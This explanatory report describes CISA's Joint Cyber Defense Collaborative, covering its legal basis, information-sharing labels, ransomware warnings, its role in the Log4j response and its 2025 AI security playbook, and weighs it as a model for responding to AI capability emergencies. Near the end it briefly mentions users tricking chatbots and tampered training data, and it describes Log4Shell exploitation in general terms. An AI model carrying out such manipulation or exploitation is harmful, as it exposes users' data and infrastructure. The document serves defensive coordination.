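# The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a model for joint emergency response by government and AI developers

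## What is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and how does it work?

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a voluntary body in which US officials and private companies plan for cyber emergencies and respond to them together. It is part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US Department of Homeland Security agency that launched it in August 2021. Cloud providers, telephone companies, security firms and infrastructure operators take part, alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Its first large test was the December 2021 emergency over a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. This history makes the JCDC a natural candidate for a model of how government and AI developers could respond together to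 a sudden danger.

Congress created CISA in 2018 to manage risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals, pipelines, banks and networks. The agency also leads the defence of civilian federal networks. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and CISA can rarely tell them what to do. Goldstein (2022), then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told a House subcommittee in *Mobilizing our Cyber Defenses* that a private company is more likely than the government to spot the early signs of an attack on American organisations.

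### Why Congress wanted a planning office

The idea for the collaborative came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress created to develop a national cyber strategy. In its March 2020 report, the commission said that the government reacted to incidents one at a time. The tools, legal powers and expertise for cyber defence were scattered across agencies, and no one had brought those agencies together with companies to agree in advance who would do what. The commission concluded that a coordinated defence of critical infrastructure during a serious attack was "unlikely to be timely or effective".

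They proposed a Joint Cyber Planning Cell under CISA, with a central planning staff and representatives of every agency that had operational cyber powers. The Cell would write its plans with companies, especially in areas where a company could block a threat at least as well as the government. It would deal only with defence, while sanctions, indictments and other ways of punishing an attacker would stay with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In a crisis, the Council would use the Cell's plans to choose a course of action, and each agency would send its part through an approval process set in advance. Most of the benefit comes from setting that process in advance, because agencies can then have the slow arguments about authority before a crisis.

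The commissioners wanted CISA to host the planners because it was already the government's main point of contact with infrastructure companies. They acknowledged that the agency lacked adequate facilities, money and support from other departments, and that Congress had left its role unclear.

Members of the commission then asked Congress for a Joint Cyber Planning Office as one of several new tools for CISA, in a statement that House Oversight Democrats published. Congress agreed in section 1715 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 (Public Law 116-283), which became law on 1 January 2021. Section 1715 added section 2215 to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which was renumbered as section 2216 that December. The provision is codified in title 6, section 665b of the U.S. Code, *Joint cyber planning office*.

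The provision establishes the office inside CISA, under a senior official whom the agency's director selects. The office must develop plans for "cyber defense operations", a term that covers defensive activities for a cybersecurity purpose. Each plan should set out coordinated actions to protect against, detect, respond to and recover from an attack. The law gives the head of the office seven duties:

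- agree procedures with other agencies for writing plans and keeping them current;
- draw on those agencies' capabilities and legal powers;
- develop the plans with private companies "to the greatest extent practicable";
- allow, where appropriate, for what an adversary might do in reply to American offensive operations;
- help people exercise the plans, using scenarios built on real threats and weaknesses;
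- help agencies draw up the further plans and agreements that fast execution needs;
- support the public bodies and companies that carry a plan out.

The sixth duty is slightly broader than the commissioners had proposed, because the further plans may include offensive and intelligence activities that support defence.

Congress also required the office to include a central planning staff and representatives of the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, the NSA, the FBI, the Department of Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies are not on that list, but the office must "regularly consult" them, along with state and local governments, infrastructure owners and the industry groups that pool threat information.

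The section does not let the office order a company to share information, repair a product or follow a plan, and it does not mention the JCDC by name. Axios' *CISA director plans proactive cybersecurity for at-risk companies* (2022) described the collaborative as congressionally mandated, but Congress mandated only the planning office. Goldstein was more careful, telling Congress that the JCDC rests on the 2021 act "among other authorities". CISA itself added the membership, the chat channels and the working habits. A later director could redesign them without a new law, but the duty to plan would remain.

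### The launch and the membership

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative on 5 August 2021 to reduce risk before an incident and unify the defence when one occurs (CISA, 2021). Jen Easterly, who had become CISA's director the month before, presented it to hackers and security researchers at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. According to Axios, she named it after the rock band AC/DC. Nextgov's *CISA Stands Up Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* (2021) reported that it would first work on ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and on a framework for incidents that affect cloud providers.

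Nine companies joined at the start. AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, listed the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft; the telecommunications companies AT&T, Lumen and Verizon; and the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye Mandiant. Power stations and hospitals depend on services these companies supply, so a change by one company can protect a very large number of customers. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had singled out this type of company for the same reason. Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the commission, welcomed the list. In remarks published by Inside Cybersecurity, he predicted that relationships built on sharing information would become partnerships in which government and company staff work side by side.

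According to Goldstein, the JCDC had more than 25 companies by April 2022. Security Magazine reported that CISA also brought in specialists in industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Easterly cited $71 million for the JCDC in a budget request from the period of the war in Ukraine, according to HSToday's *CISA Director Warns of Threat of ‘Cascading Attacks’ from Russia Like NotPetya*. CISA's workforce was later cut, and the agency was still recovering in October 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*.

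CISA's FAQ gives the fullest account of who may join the JCDC. The agency welcomes any critical infrastructure organisation, and any other organisation with cybersecurity expertise and useful insight into attackers' activity. Besides the agencies that Congress named, the Treasury, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration take part when a subject concerns them. More than 100 cyber defence organisations abroad, often known as CERTs, exchange warnings with the JCDC. CISA gives some participants only a limited partnership, but they can still pass on critical information.

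In return, members take on a few obligations, though none are legally enforceable. They must share information as well as receive it. CISA calls this a "reciprocal expectation" and applies it to the government side too. Participants should send in tips, add what they know to other people's findings and help build a picture of an attacker's wider campaign. They must also follow strict limits on sharing information further. The people a company sends must do operational work, such as analysing threats, managing software flaws or responding to incidents, so it cannot send a lobbyist.

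CISA is also clear about the JCDC's limits. The JCDC is not a regulator and cannot write rules or fine anyone. Debates over national cybersecurity policy belong in other bodies, such as the councils through which each industry deals with the government. Joining does not affect a company's chances of winning a federal contract, or bring an endorsement of its products. Members can also keep their existing partnerships with other agencies, such as a defence contractor's work with the NSA's collaboration centre or an electricity company's with the Department of Energy's. The JCDC tries to bring together the findings from these separate efforts.

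Although the JCDC has a long membership list, most of its efforts involve no more than 20 organisations, and many are much smaller, because CISA picks participants for what they know about the problem. The agency presents small groups as necessary for trust, since people talk more freely about a break-in when they know who is listening. CSC 2.0 (2024), the project that carries on the Solarium Commission's work, treated the same figure as a shortcoming, and still wanted Congress to create a much broader platform on which agencies, companies and foreign partners could share and analyse threat information in real time. Both positions have merit. A group of 20 can agree on a plan, but it will not include everyone an attack might hit, so its usefulness depends largely on how well its findings reach organisations outside the group.

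### From priorities to published advice

Each year, CISA first decides which of the JCDC's defence plans matter most. For 2024 it chose three areas: operations by "advanced persistent threats" (patient, well-resourced attackers who usually work for a state), the general level of security across the country, and emerging technology, which brought AI into the JCDC's programme.

Next, participants write the plan. A deliberate plan deals with a danger they expect to face some day, and it can take months to write. A crisis action plan deals with one that is already taking shape. For both, the group works out what each agency and company can do, in what order, and what signs would show that the situation had entered a new phase. The subjects are often quite narrow. CISA's *JCDC Plans & Resources* includes work on pipelines, open source software in industrial equipment, an incident guide for water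 utilities, and remote management tools. Support firms use these tools to control their customers' computers from a distance, and intruders who hijack one gain the same control.

Each plan has its own procedure for setting it in motion, and CISA, another agency or the companies may carry it out, depending on the subject. This suits a voluntary body that handles such different problems. But participants have to agree for each plan who decides to start it, and they have to do so before the emergency for the planning to be of any use.

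Participants then test the plan. In a tabletop exercise, an organiser presents a developing scenario and participants discuss what each organisation would do at every stage. This tends to expose problems such as a missing telephone number or two agencies that each thought the other was in charge. CISA's fact sheet *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* promises regular exercises and assessments to measure how well the plans work. Axios reported that by August 2022 the JCDC was preparing exercises for finance, energy and telecommunications, and that some of the exercises might include simulated attacks.

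Participants share information whether or not a plan is under way, much of it on Slack, a commercial chat service. Some channels are permanent and serve a single industry. Others open for a single problem and close when it is over, and smaller ones handle sensitive operations. CISA also keeps "always-in" channels, which may be quiet for long stretches but let the right people convene immediately. It sends announcements that need no reply by bulk email and through the Homeland Security Information Network, a government portal.

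Every participant marks the information it sends, commonly with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share it. An international association of incident response teams maintains the protocol. The sender chooses the label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing more widely than it allows.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
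| Red | Only the individual people who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| Amber | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose a security company finds the internet address of a server from which criminals control their victims' machines. It might first share the address under red, in a channel with six named analysts, while they check it. If the company then moved it to amber, those analysts could search their own companies' networks and warn their clients. Once the criminals could gain nothing from learning of the discovery, the company could agree to clear, and CISA could publish the address in a public warning. The colours are a convention and have no legal force. CISA also works out with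 the sender where a submission may go, and relies on exemptions in the freedom of information law to keep trade secrets and other protected material from public release. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Information Sharing Act) also gives some protection to companies that meet certain conditions.

In the last stage, a group that has worked out how an attacker operates publishes its findings in an advisory, which describes the attacker's methods, the traces to look for and the steps that block them. CISA may credit the companies that helped, if they agree. Industry groups known as information sharing and analysis centres pass the advice on to their members, so work by 20 organisations can help a small-town water utility that has never heard of the JCDC.

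The JCDC had set out to write plans, but a CISA official, Alaina Clark, said in December 2022 that the agency had put defence planning on hold to deal with immediate threats and was only then starting on it (Friedman, 2022, *CISA moves into Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative planning phase*). Some lawmakers were already complaining that the administration's cyber offices spent too much time responding to attacks and too little preventing them. The delay is understandable given Log4j and then the war in Ukraine, but it shows how easily responding to emergencies takes time away from preparing for them when the same people do both.

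### Ukraine and the ransomware warnings

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the exception, because the JCDC planned for it in advance. As Russian troops gathered on the border, American officials worried that Russia might respond to Western sanctions by attacking US infrastructure. CISA and its JCDC partners wrote a plan that divided the crisis into phases and set objectives for government and companies in each. Goldstein told Congress that they ran a tabletop exercise on the plan in mid-February 2022. On 23 February researchers identified a new program that wiped computers in Ukraine, and the invasion began the next day.

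Members then put the plan into practice. Analysts from agencies and companies used the JCDC's channels to exchange technical details of the attacks in Ukraine and study them as they happened. CISA opened extra lines to the largest American energy and financial companies to warn them early of Russian activity, and worked with members on a catalogue of free security tools for organisations that could not afford their own. CrowdStrike's head of intelligence said in *Testimony on Securing Critical Infrastructure Against Russian Cyber Threats* (Meyers, 2022) that his firm had worked through the JCDC with selected companies over the previous few weeks to disrupt malicious Russian infrastructure.

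It is hard to say how much harm this prevented. Goldstein spoke for the agency that ran the effort and Meyers for a member, and both described what participants did rather than attacks that failed because of it. Their testimony is still good evidence that the JCDC could get competing companies and several agencies to agree on a plan and rehearse it before the crisis began. However, the government had fairly long notice, because troops take months to mass on a border.

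The war also led the government to use its formal system for responding to significant cyber incidents, which includes the National Cyber Incident Response Plan and temporary Unified Coordination Groups. The Secretary of Homeland Security set up one of these groups in this case to align federal agencies under a senior CISA official. The JCDC contributes to the system's planning and gives it a ready-made channel to companies, but does not command or replace it.

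Of all the JCDC's work, the ransomware warnings have the most published numbers. The warnings are possible because a ransomware gang often waits for hours or days after breaking into a network before it steals or encrypts anything. According to CISA's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, the process starts when a security researcher, an infrastructure provider or a threat intelligence company notices signs of an early intrusion and sends a tip to the JCDC. CISA's field staff then contact the victim and advise on how to get the intruder out. When the victim is abroad, CISA goes through the national response team there.

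The scheme grew fast. CISA warned more than 60 organisations in roughly the first three months of 2023, including energy companies, hospitals and water utilities, according to its *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023). It sent more than 1,200 warnings over the whole year, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that recipients included more than 150 American healthcare organisations. CISA sent another 2,131 warnings in 2024, bringing the total to 3,368, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration*. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, which DeGrazia wrote after a talk with a CISA official, gives a later figure of more than 4,300 warnings and an estimated $9 billion in damage potentially prevented.

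The count of warnings shows that tips arrive and that staff act on them. The $9 billion figure deserves more caution, because it works out at about $2.1 million per warning, which is a lot if some recipients reacted too late and some intruders would have failed anyway. CISA did confirm in 2023 that many of the first 60 or so organisations warned had removed the intruder before any encryption or theft, without saying how many. The JCDC also shares the credit with field offices around the country, which deliver the warnings after it takes in the tips. Even so, the mechanism is persuasive. Someone outside government sees a danger before the victim does and reports it through a standing channel, which gives the victim hours, or with luck days, to act.

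### What a capability emergency is

The same sequence could matter for AI. A capability emergency is a sudden gain in what AI can do that threatens serious harm to a country before defences or rules have adapted, whether or not anyone has attacked. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the companies most likely to encounter one first. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

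Imagine that an AI developer has just finished training a model. Over the weekend, its testers give the model a copy of the control software that many American water utilities use. Within an hour, the model finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack, using a few dollars' worth of computing. Nobody has attacked a utility, and perhaps nobody else can yet. But the utilities would need months to repair their equipment, and a rival developer may be only weeks from a model that can do the same.

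On the Monday, no single organisation knows enough to act well. The developer understands the model but doesn't know how the waterworks operates. The firm that makes the control software can write a fix once it hears of the flaw, the utilities know which pumps they can safely take offline, and an intelligence agency may have a view on how close a foreign government is to the same ability. Without a standing body that already has permanent staff, members, channels and plans, somebody at the developer has to start phoning people and decide during the call how much to disclose. The JCDC was built for a similar problem. It has brought together competitors and agencies that hold different information, with labels that control who can receive it, and has at least some experience of rehearsing a plan. It also shows that an agency can assemble such a group quickly and without forcing anyone to join,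 which will appeal to a government that is reluctant to regulate AI.

The JCDC is most like a joint response to an AI capability emergency when the work is repair, which means fixing a flaw and warning utilities before an attacker finds the flaw. In a capability emergency, someone must also decide whether the developer should release the model, and to whom first. The JCDC fits that decision less well, because its members send analysts and incident responders and its rules direct policy questions elsewhere.

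## What did the Collaborative do during the Log4j emergency?

The JCDC was four months old when the Log4j emergency began in December 2021. Responding to the emergency consisted almost entirely of fixing vulnerable software. Two days after the flaw became public, JCDC members shared information on a call, and two days after that CISA published a list of affected products that anyone could read and add to. The effect of this work is harder to judge, because many of the people who praised the JCDC belonged to it or ran it.

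### A flaw inside other people's software

Most programs keep a record of events, such as who logged in and what went wrong. Log4j is free software that writes these records for programs in the Java language. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports hundreds of open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By mid-December 2021, almost 7,000 other open source projects relied on Log4j, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Department of Homeland Security set up this board of officials and industry experts to investigate major incidents, and Log4j was its first case.

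The flaw came from a feature the volunteers accepted in 2013, which let Log4j treat part of a message as an instruction to look something up, even on another computer. Suppose an attacker types text into a website's username box that includes the address of a machine the attacker controls. The login fails and the website records the attempt. Log4j then reads the address, fetches a program from that machine and runs it. The attacker now controls the website's server and can steal data or install ransomware.

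Attackers needed no password and very little skill to exploit the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell. Government analysts gave it a severity score of 10 out of 10. Attackers could also reach machines that had no direct connection to the internet, because a website might pass the attacker's text to another system that used Log4j.

Finding Log4j was often harder than fixing it. A company might buy a payroll program built with a reporting tool that itself used Log4j, and nobody in that chain had to tell the next what their product contained. Apache, like most open source groups, keeps no record of who uses its software. Common scanning tools had trouble finding copies inside other components, and customers often had to wait for each software maker to repair its own product. A "software bill of materials", which lists a program's components, should have helped, but when the board spoke to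 groups representing organisations that used such lists, none reported finding Log4j that way.

### From a private email to an international warning

The main steps took four weeks. The dates below come from the board and CISA's notices, and the last column shows whether each step was voluntary or required.

| Date in 2021 | Who acted | What they shared or did | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
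| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China | Emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a demonstration of an attack | Voluntary |
| 5–6 December | Apache's volunteers | Added a repair to Log4j's public code and posted a test version, with no security warning | Voluntary |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company | Posted a partly hidden picture of an attack on WeChat, a messaging service | Voluntary |
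| 10 December | Apache | Released the repaired version and published the flaw's official identifier | Voluntary |
| 10 December | CISA | Urged everyone to update, and added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using | Compulsory for federal civilian agencies, advice for others |
| 11 December | CISA and JCDC members | Announced a senior leadership group and shared early findings | Voluntary |
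| 13 December | CISA | Opened a guidance page and a public list of affected products | Voluntary |
| 17 December | CISA | Ordered agencies to find and deal with the flaw, then report back | Compulsory for federal civilian agencies |
| 22 December | Eight agencies from five countries | Published joint technical advice | Voluntary |

The board's account describes no role for the JCDC in the first two weeks. Apache thought it impractical to keep the flaw secret until everyone was ready, because so many organisations used Log4j. Its volunteers developed the fix in public, as open source projects often do, and this may have revealed the flaw. BoundaryX's post analysed the test version of 6 December, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had found the flaw by studying the fix, though it could not confirm this. The Alibaba engineer told Apache about the post, and Apache brought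 forward its official release.

Attackers and researchers then began searching the internet for vulnerable machines. One technology company saw a surge of scanning less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Many of the people the board interviewed first heard about Log4j on social media, especially Twitter, so the government was not the first to raise the alarm.

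CISA could at least immediately require civilian agencies to repair the Log4j flaw. Five weeks earlier, it had ordered them to repair any flaw listed in its catalogue, and it added Log4j on 10 December. CISA explained in Easterly's statement the next day that a listing compels those agencies to act and only "signals" to everyone else.

Easterly also announced the JCDC's senior leadership group, set up to coordinate the response and give agencies and companies a common view of where the flaw was and how attackers were using it. On that Saturday afternoon, JCDC members held what Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks later called a "snap call". Competing companies told the government and each other what they were seeing before anyone had a complete picture.

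CISA then opened several Slack channels for the emergency. In one, JCDC companies and other large technology firms shared information about attackers' methods and the traces they left. Another was for the government agencies. JCDC members also gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat, which it would otherwise have seen only when the companies published them days later. Some of the material never became public, but CISA could use it when writing its own advice.

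The two products of 13 December were for people outside the Collaborative. The guidance page collected advice for executives and technical staff, including material from outside organisations that CISA trusted. CISA was in a hurry, so it also shared some tools it had not checked, and told readers to verify them.

The public list was probably the more useful of the two, because it helped organizations find Log4j. CISA put it on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. A hospital's technical staff could look up the products they used, see whether each one contained the flaw, and find out what to do about it. Anyone could propose an addition. Federal News Network's *Officials say Log4j response proves out promise of new public-private partnership* reported that CISA filled the list with information from the JCDC and elsewhere. Some of the credit belongs to people outside the JCDC,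 since the researcher Kevin Beaumont and staff of the Dutch government's cyber security centre gave critical help in setting up the list, and many other researchers and software makers contributed entries.

Four days later, CISA made the list part of an order. The order, *ED 22-02* (2021), gave civilian agencies until 5 pm on 23 December to identify the systems that accepted data from the internet and check their software against the list. They then had to update anything affected, protect it in another approved way or take it off the network. They also had to assume that an intruder had already got in and look for signs of one. By 28 December they had to report the affected software and what they had done about it.

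CISA's order did not apply to the military, the intelligence agencies, national security systems or private companies. On 20 December nearly 5,000 people joined a call for infrastructure organisations, where Goldstein encouraged those outside the federal government to consider taking similar steps. CISA said afterwards that it had led the response "through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative". The JCDC's members helped produce the advice, but only CISA could issue the order.

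The international advisory, CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, added more detailed steps, including some for operators of industrial equipment. The eight agencies recommended that organisations isolate suspect machines until they had fixed them and checked the fix. They also credited JCDC companies with helping on the earlier guidance. By then researchers had found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache had replaced its first fix twice. Apache released another version on 28 December. Defenders who had updated promptly on 10 December therefore had to update again.

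Private companies also came under legal pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. On 4 January 2022 it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j and similar flaws. CISA told the board of anecdotal reports that the warning had led many worried companies to act. The board then recommended that other regulators use their own powers to get companies to follow CISA's advice. Voluntary cooperation was a good way to work out what companies should do, but some companies apparently didn't do it until they were threatened with enforcement.

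### How good is the evidence that the JCDC helped?

CISA's leaders called the response a "proof of concept" for the JCDC while it was still going on, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA’s Easterly and Goldstein say Log4j response offers ‘proof of concept’*. In February 2022, the agency's chief of staff, Kiersten Todt, said that CISA had become "the single authoritative source" for government and industry, Federal News Network reported.

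Many of the people doing the repairs told the board that they had received a flood of alerts from researchers, software makers, journalists and agencies, and had struggled to find instructions they could confidently hand to their teams. Some said that unchecked social media posts occasionally appeared before official guidance. The board also heard praise for CISA's advice, but recommended that the agency expand its ability to publish authoritative information.

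Two JCDC companies testified at a Senate hearing on 8 February, and their testimony was more cautious than some of the press coverage (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, 2023). Brad Arkin, Cisco's head of security, said the JCDC "definitely added value". Its members' reports showed Cisco which techniques attackers were actually using, which helped the company decide what to defend first. Arkin also asked the government to keep such information unclassified where it could, because executives can do little with a warning they cannot pass on to their engineers.

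FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* placed this praise next to Arkin's account of Cisco's speed, but Arkin had told the senators that Cisco was faster because of past lessons and its investments in automation and security. In 2014, after a similar flaw called Heartbleed, Cisco took 50 days to list its affected products and several more weeks to publish the repairs. With Log4j, it published repairs for the products its customers run themselves within about two weeks.

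FCW also reported that the JCDC had helped underfunded organisations. Senator Maggie Hassan asked both company witnesses about such help for hospitals, schools and small businesses. Miller-Osborn described guidance that the JCDC could develop for them, and Arkin praised CISA for telling defenders which flaws to fix first. Neither named an organisation that the JCDC had helped during the emergency.

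The board's report is better evidence because it drew on nearly 80 organisations and individuals. The board wrote that a number of them considered the JCDC an important catalyst for sharing information. Its footnotes cite two sources for this, an unnamed executive at a security company and Chris DeRusha, the federal government's chief information security officer, who was also a member of the board. A Homeland Security official chaired the board, a Google executive was deputy chair, and other members came from CISA, Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. The count of 17 early analyses came from Goldstein, whose division at CISA was leading the response.

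The praise may still be right. People outside the JCDC could not see its channels, so any account of them has to come largely from insiders. The claim about the 17 analyses is also specific, which makes it better evidence than general praise. But it is evidence of how early CISA received information, and the board did not work out how many intrusions CISA prevented by having it sooner.

When the board finished its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had feared. Still, one security company investigated several ransomware incidents that involved Log4j in the first three months of that year. The board was cautious about its finding because many organisations did not record attacks through Log4j, reporting was mostly voluntary, and no one kept a central count.

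The repairs also took a lot of staff time. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly what 16 people work in a year. Organisations put off other important work, including the repair of other flaws, and the board worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Apache's president, David Nalley, told the Senate committee that about 30% of Log4j downloads from the main source for Java developers, or roughly 10,000 an hour, were still of vulnerable versions in mid-January 2022, more than a month after the first warnings.

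No good comparison isolates the JCDC's effect. Log4j hit almost every large organisation at once, and members and non-members could all read the same public advice. Heartbleed is a poor baseline because seven years of investment separated the two events. The board looked at two other countries but did not measure whether either did better than the United States. Israeli officials credited having the right people and resources in place for their critical infrastructure, while British officials used a new system for ranking flaws and held a live question session for defenders.

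Its clearest finding about success was that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. This preparation probably mattered more than JCDC membership. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the JCDC got useful information to CISA a few days sooner and gave rival companies a place to exchange information over a weekend. The time saved was useful because attackers began scanning for vulnerable systems within hours.

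### What became of the review board

In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), the Cyber Safety Review Board asked for the structure, powers and resources that would make it "built to last". The board later found that an intrusion into government accounts had been preventable, and it criticised Microsoft's security culture. It then began a fourth review, into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies.

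The board never finished that review. President Trump dismissed all 15 members on his first full day back in office in January 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In a memo, the acting Homeland Security secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. The department also dismissed its other advisers, including its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Lawfare noted that the administration had kept the executive order under which the review board was set up, so it could appoint new members without starting again.

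Senators including Mark Warner asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill that November would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

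The loss of the board makes the JCDC harder to judge. The board's members had ties to the companies and agencies they reviewed, but they still published findings that contradicted CISA's more generous account of itself. An emergency body is less likely to publish such findings if no one else reviews its work.

### Why companies could cooperate so quickly

Preparation deserves some of the credit. The JCDC's members already knew whom to call, and CISA already had its catalogue and its legal power over civilian agencies. But the emergency was also unusually easy to cooperate on.

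The flaw was already public when the JCDC became involved, so members did not have to decide whether to reveal it or worry that a leak from a Slack channel would alert attackers to it. A company could describe the attacks it was seeing without admitting to a mistake of its own, because a volunteer project had written Log4j and almost everyone had used it.

A fix also existed. Apache's first version of it turned out to be incomplete, but from 10 December the basic advice was to find Log4j and update it. Where no update was available yet, defenders could block suspicious traffic, delete the faulty part or disconnect the machine. The JCDC's members could therefore spend their time on how to spread and apply a remedy, without having to invent one or argue over whether to withdraw a profitable product from the market.

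Companies gained little by staying silent. Customers were already asking whether their products were safe, and security firms were going to publish their analyses anyway, partly to advertise their expertise. The firms lost at most a few days' head start by sharing those analyses early.

Alibaba may have been punished after one of its engineers reported the flaw. News organisations reported that the Chinese government had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company because it was slow to tell officials about Log4j. The board could not confirm the reason, but it feared that punishing a company whose engineer had followed accepted practice would discourage other researchers from reporting flaws. The whole response depended on that engineer's email, which went out before any official body was involved.

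Even under these conditions, people had to work through weekends and the December holidays. According to Federal News Network, Chris Inglis, then the White House's National Cyber Director, called the response magnificent but warned that repeating it "again, and again, and again" would not be a strategy. A capability emergency could be harder from the start, because a frontier developer may have no fix to offer and could lose money or its lead over competitors by disclosing the problem.

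## What does the 2025 AI playbook ask of AI developers?

In January 2025 CISA asked AI developers to tell the government and each other about attacks they were seeing on AI systems, as JCDC members had done for Log4j. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook sets out what to report, where to send it and what CISA will do next. Everything in it is voluntary. The process suits a break-in at an AI company fairly well, but it doesn't really cover a capability emergency that begins with a surprising test result, because CISA wrote it for attacks and security flaws.

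### Two exercises and a draft

CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities* committed the JCDC to reducing the likelihood and impact of AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. The JCDC did this work through JCDC.AI, its planning group for AI providers, companies that sell security for AI, and infrastructure operators. Some, such as Microsoft, had belonged to the JCDC since its launch. Others were new to working with CISA, so the group began with an exercise.

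The first tabletop exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* counted 15 companies, and reported that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers. CISA kept the details private at the time, but later listed the scenario among its public exercise materials.

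Participants spent much of the day on basic questions, such as what counts as an AI incident and what information each side needs. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. He also told CyberScoop that new and older members needed a common vocabulary. These results are modest, but knowing whom to call had already helped during the Log4j response.

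Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters in September. More than 90 experts, including some from the financial sector, worked through an AI security incident aimed at financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants this time also tried out a draft of the playbook, and they included infrastructure companies that were building AI into their own operations. The draft made this a harder test than the Reston exercise, because a written procedure can be wrong in ways that a general discussion cannot.

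CISA said about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services contributed to the playbook, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2025). Several leading frontier developers therefore helped shape the procedure, but that does not commit them to using it. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises let companies meet the other participants, "look them in the eye" and judge whether they would handle the companies' information as promised.

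In *Thoughts*, Lucas, one of the participants, praised how CISA ran the exercise but was less sure that the group had found the right problem. He considered "information sharing" too broad a goal because the Department of Justice and the Department of Defense have different missions and legal powers, and a company's customers, suppliers and competitors may all be in the same group. He suspected that companies had enough channels but held back because sharing seemed to carry more risk than benefit. He also found it hard to imagine one set of rules for broadcasting information to everybody.

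The playbook describes what information a company should send, and the company can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who receives it. The company still has to judge whether sending it is worth the risk.

### What developers should report

CISA wants partners to share information "early and often". Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that this is because AI systems are complex and the cause of a security problem can be difficult to find. Suppose a bank's chatbot starts revealing customers' details. A user may have tricked it, someone may have tampered with its training data, or an engineer may have connected it to the wrong database. If the bank waits to share this until it knows the cause, other companies with the same fault could remain exposed for weeks.

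CISA asks developers to share some information before anything has gone wrong, including reports of malicious activity, trends, assessments and publications that have not yet come out. For example, a developer about to publish a study of criminals misusing its model could give the JCDC an early copy. That would give CISA the same kind of head start it got from the 17 early analyses during Log4j.

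The playbook has two checklists for specific problems, one for attacks under way and one for newly found vulnerabilities. The fact sheet combines them in a single form with nine headings. Many of the questions would also apply to an ordinary hack, such as when it happened, which internet addresses were involved, who was affected, and how confident the reporter is. Others are specific to AI and cover the model's name, version and architecture, its training data, the tools and outside systems it could use, and the text of any hostile prompt together with the model's response.

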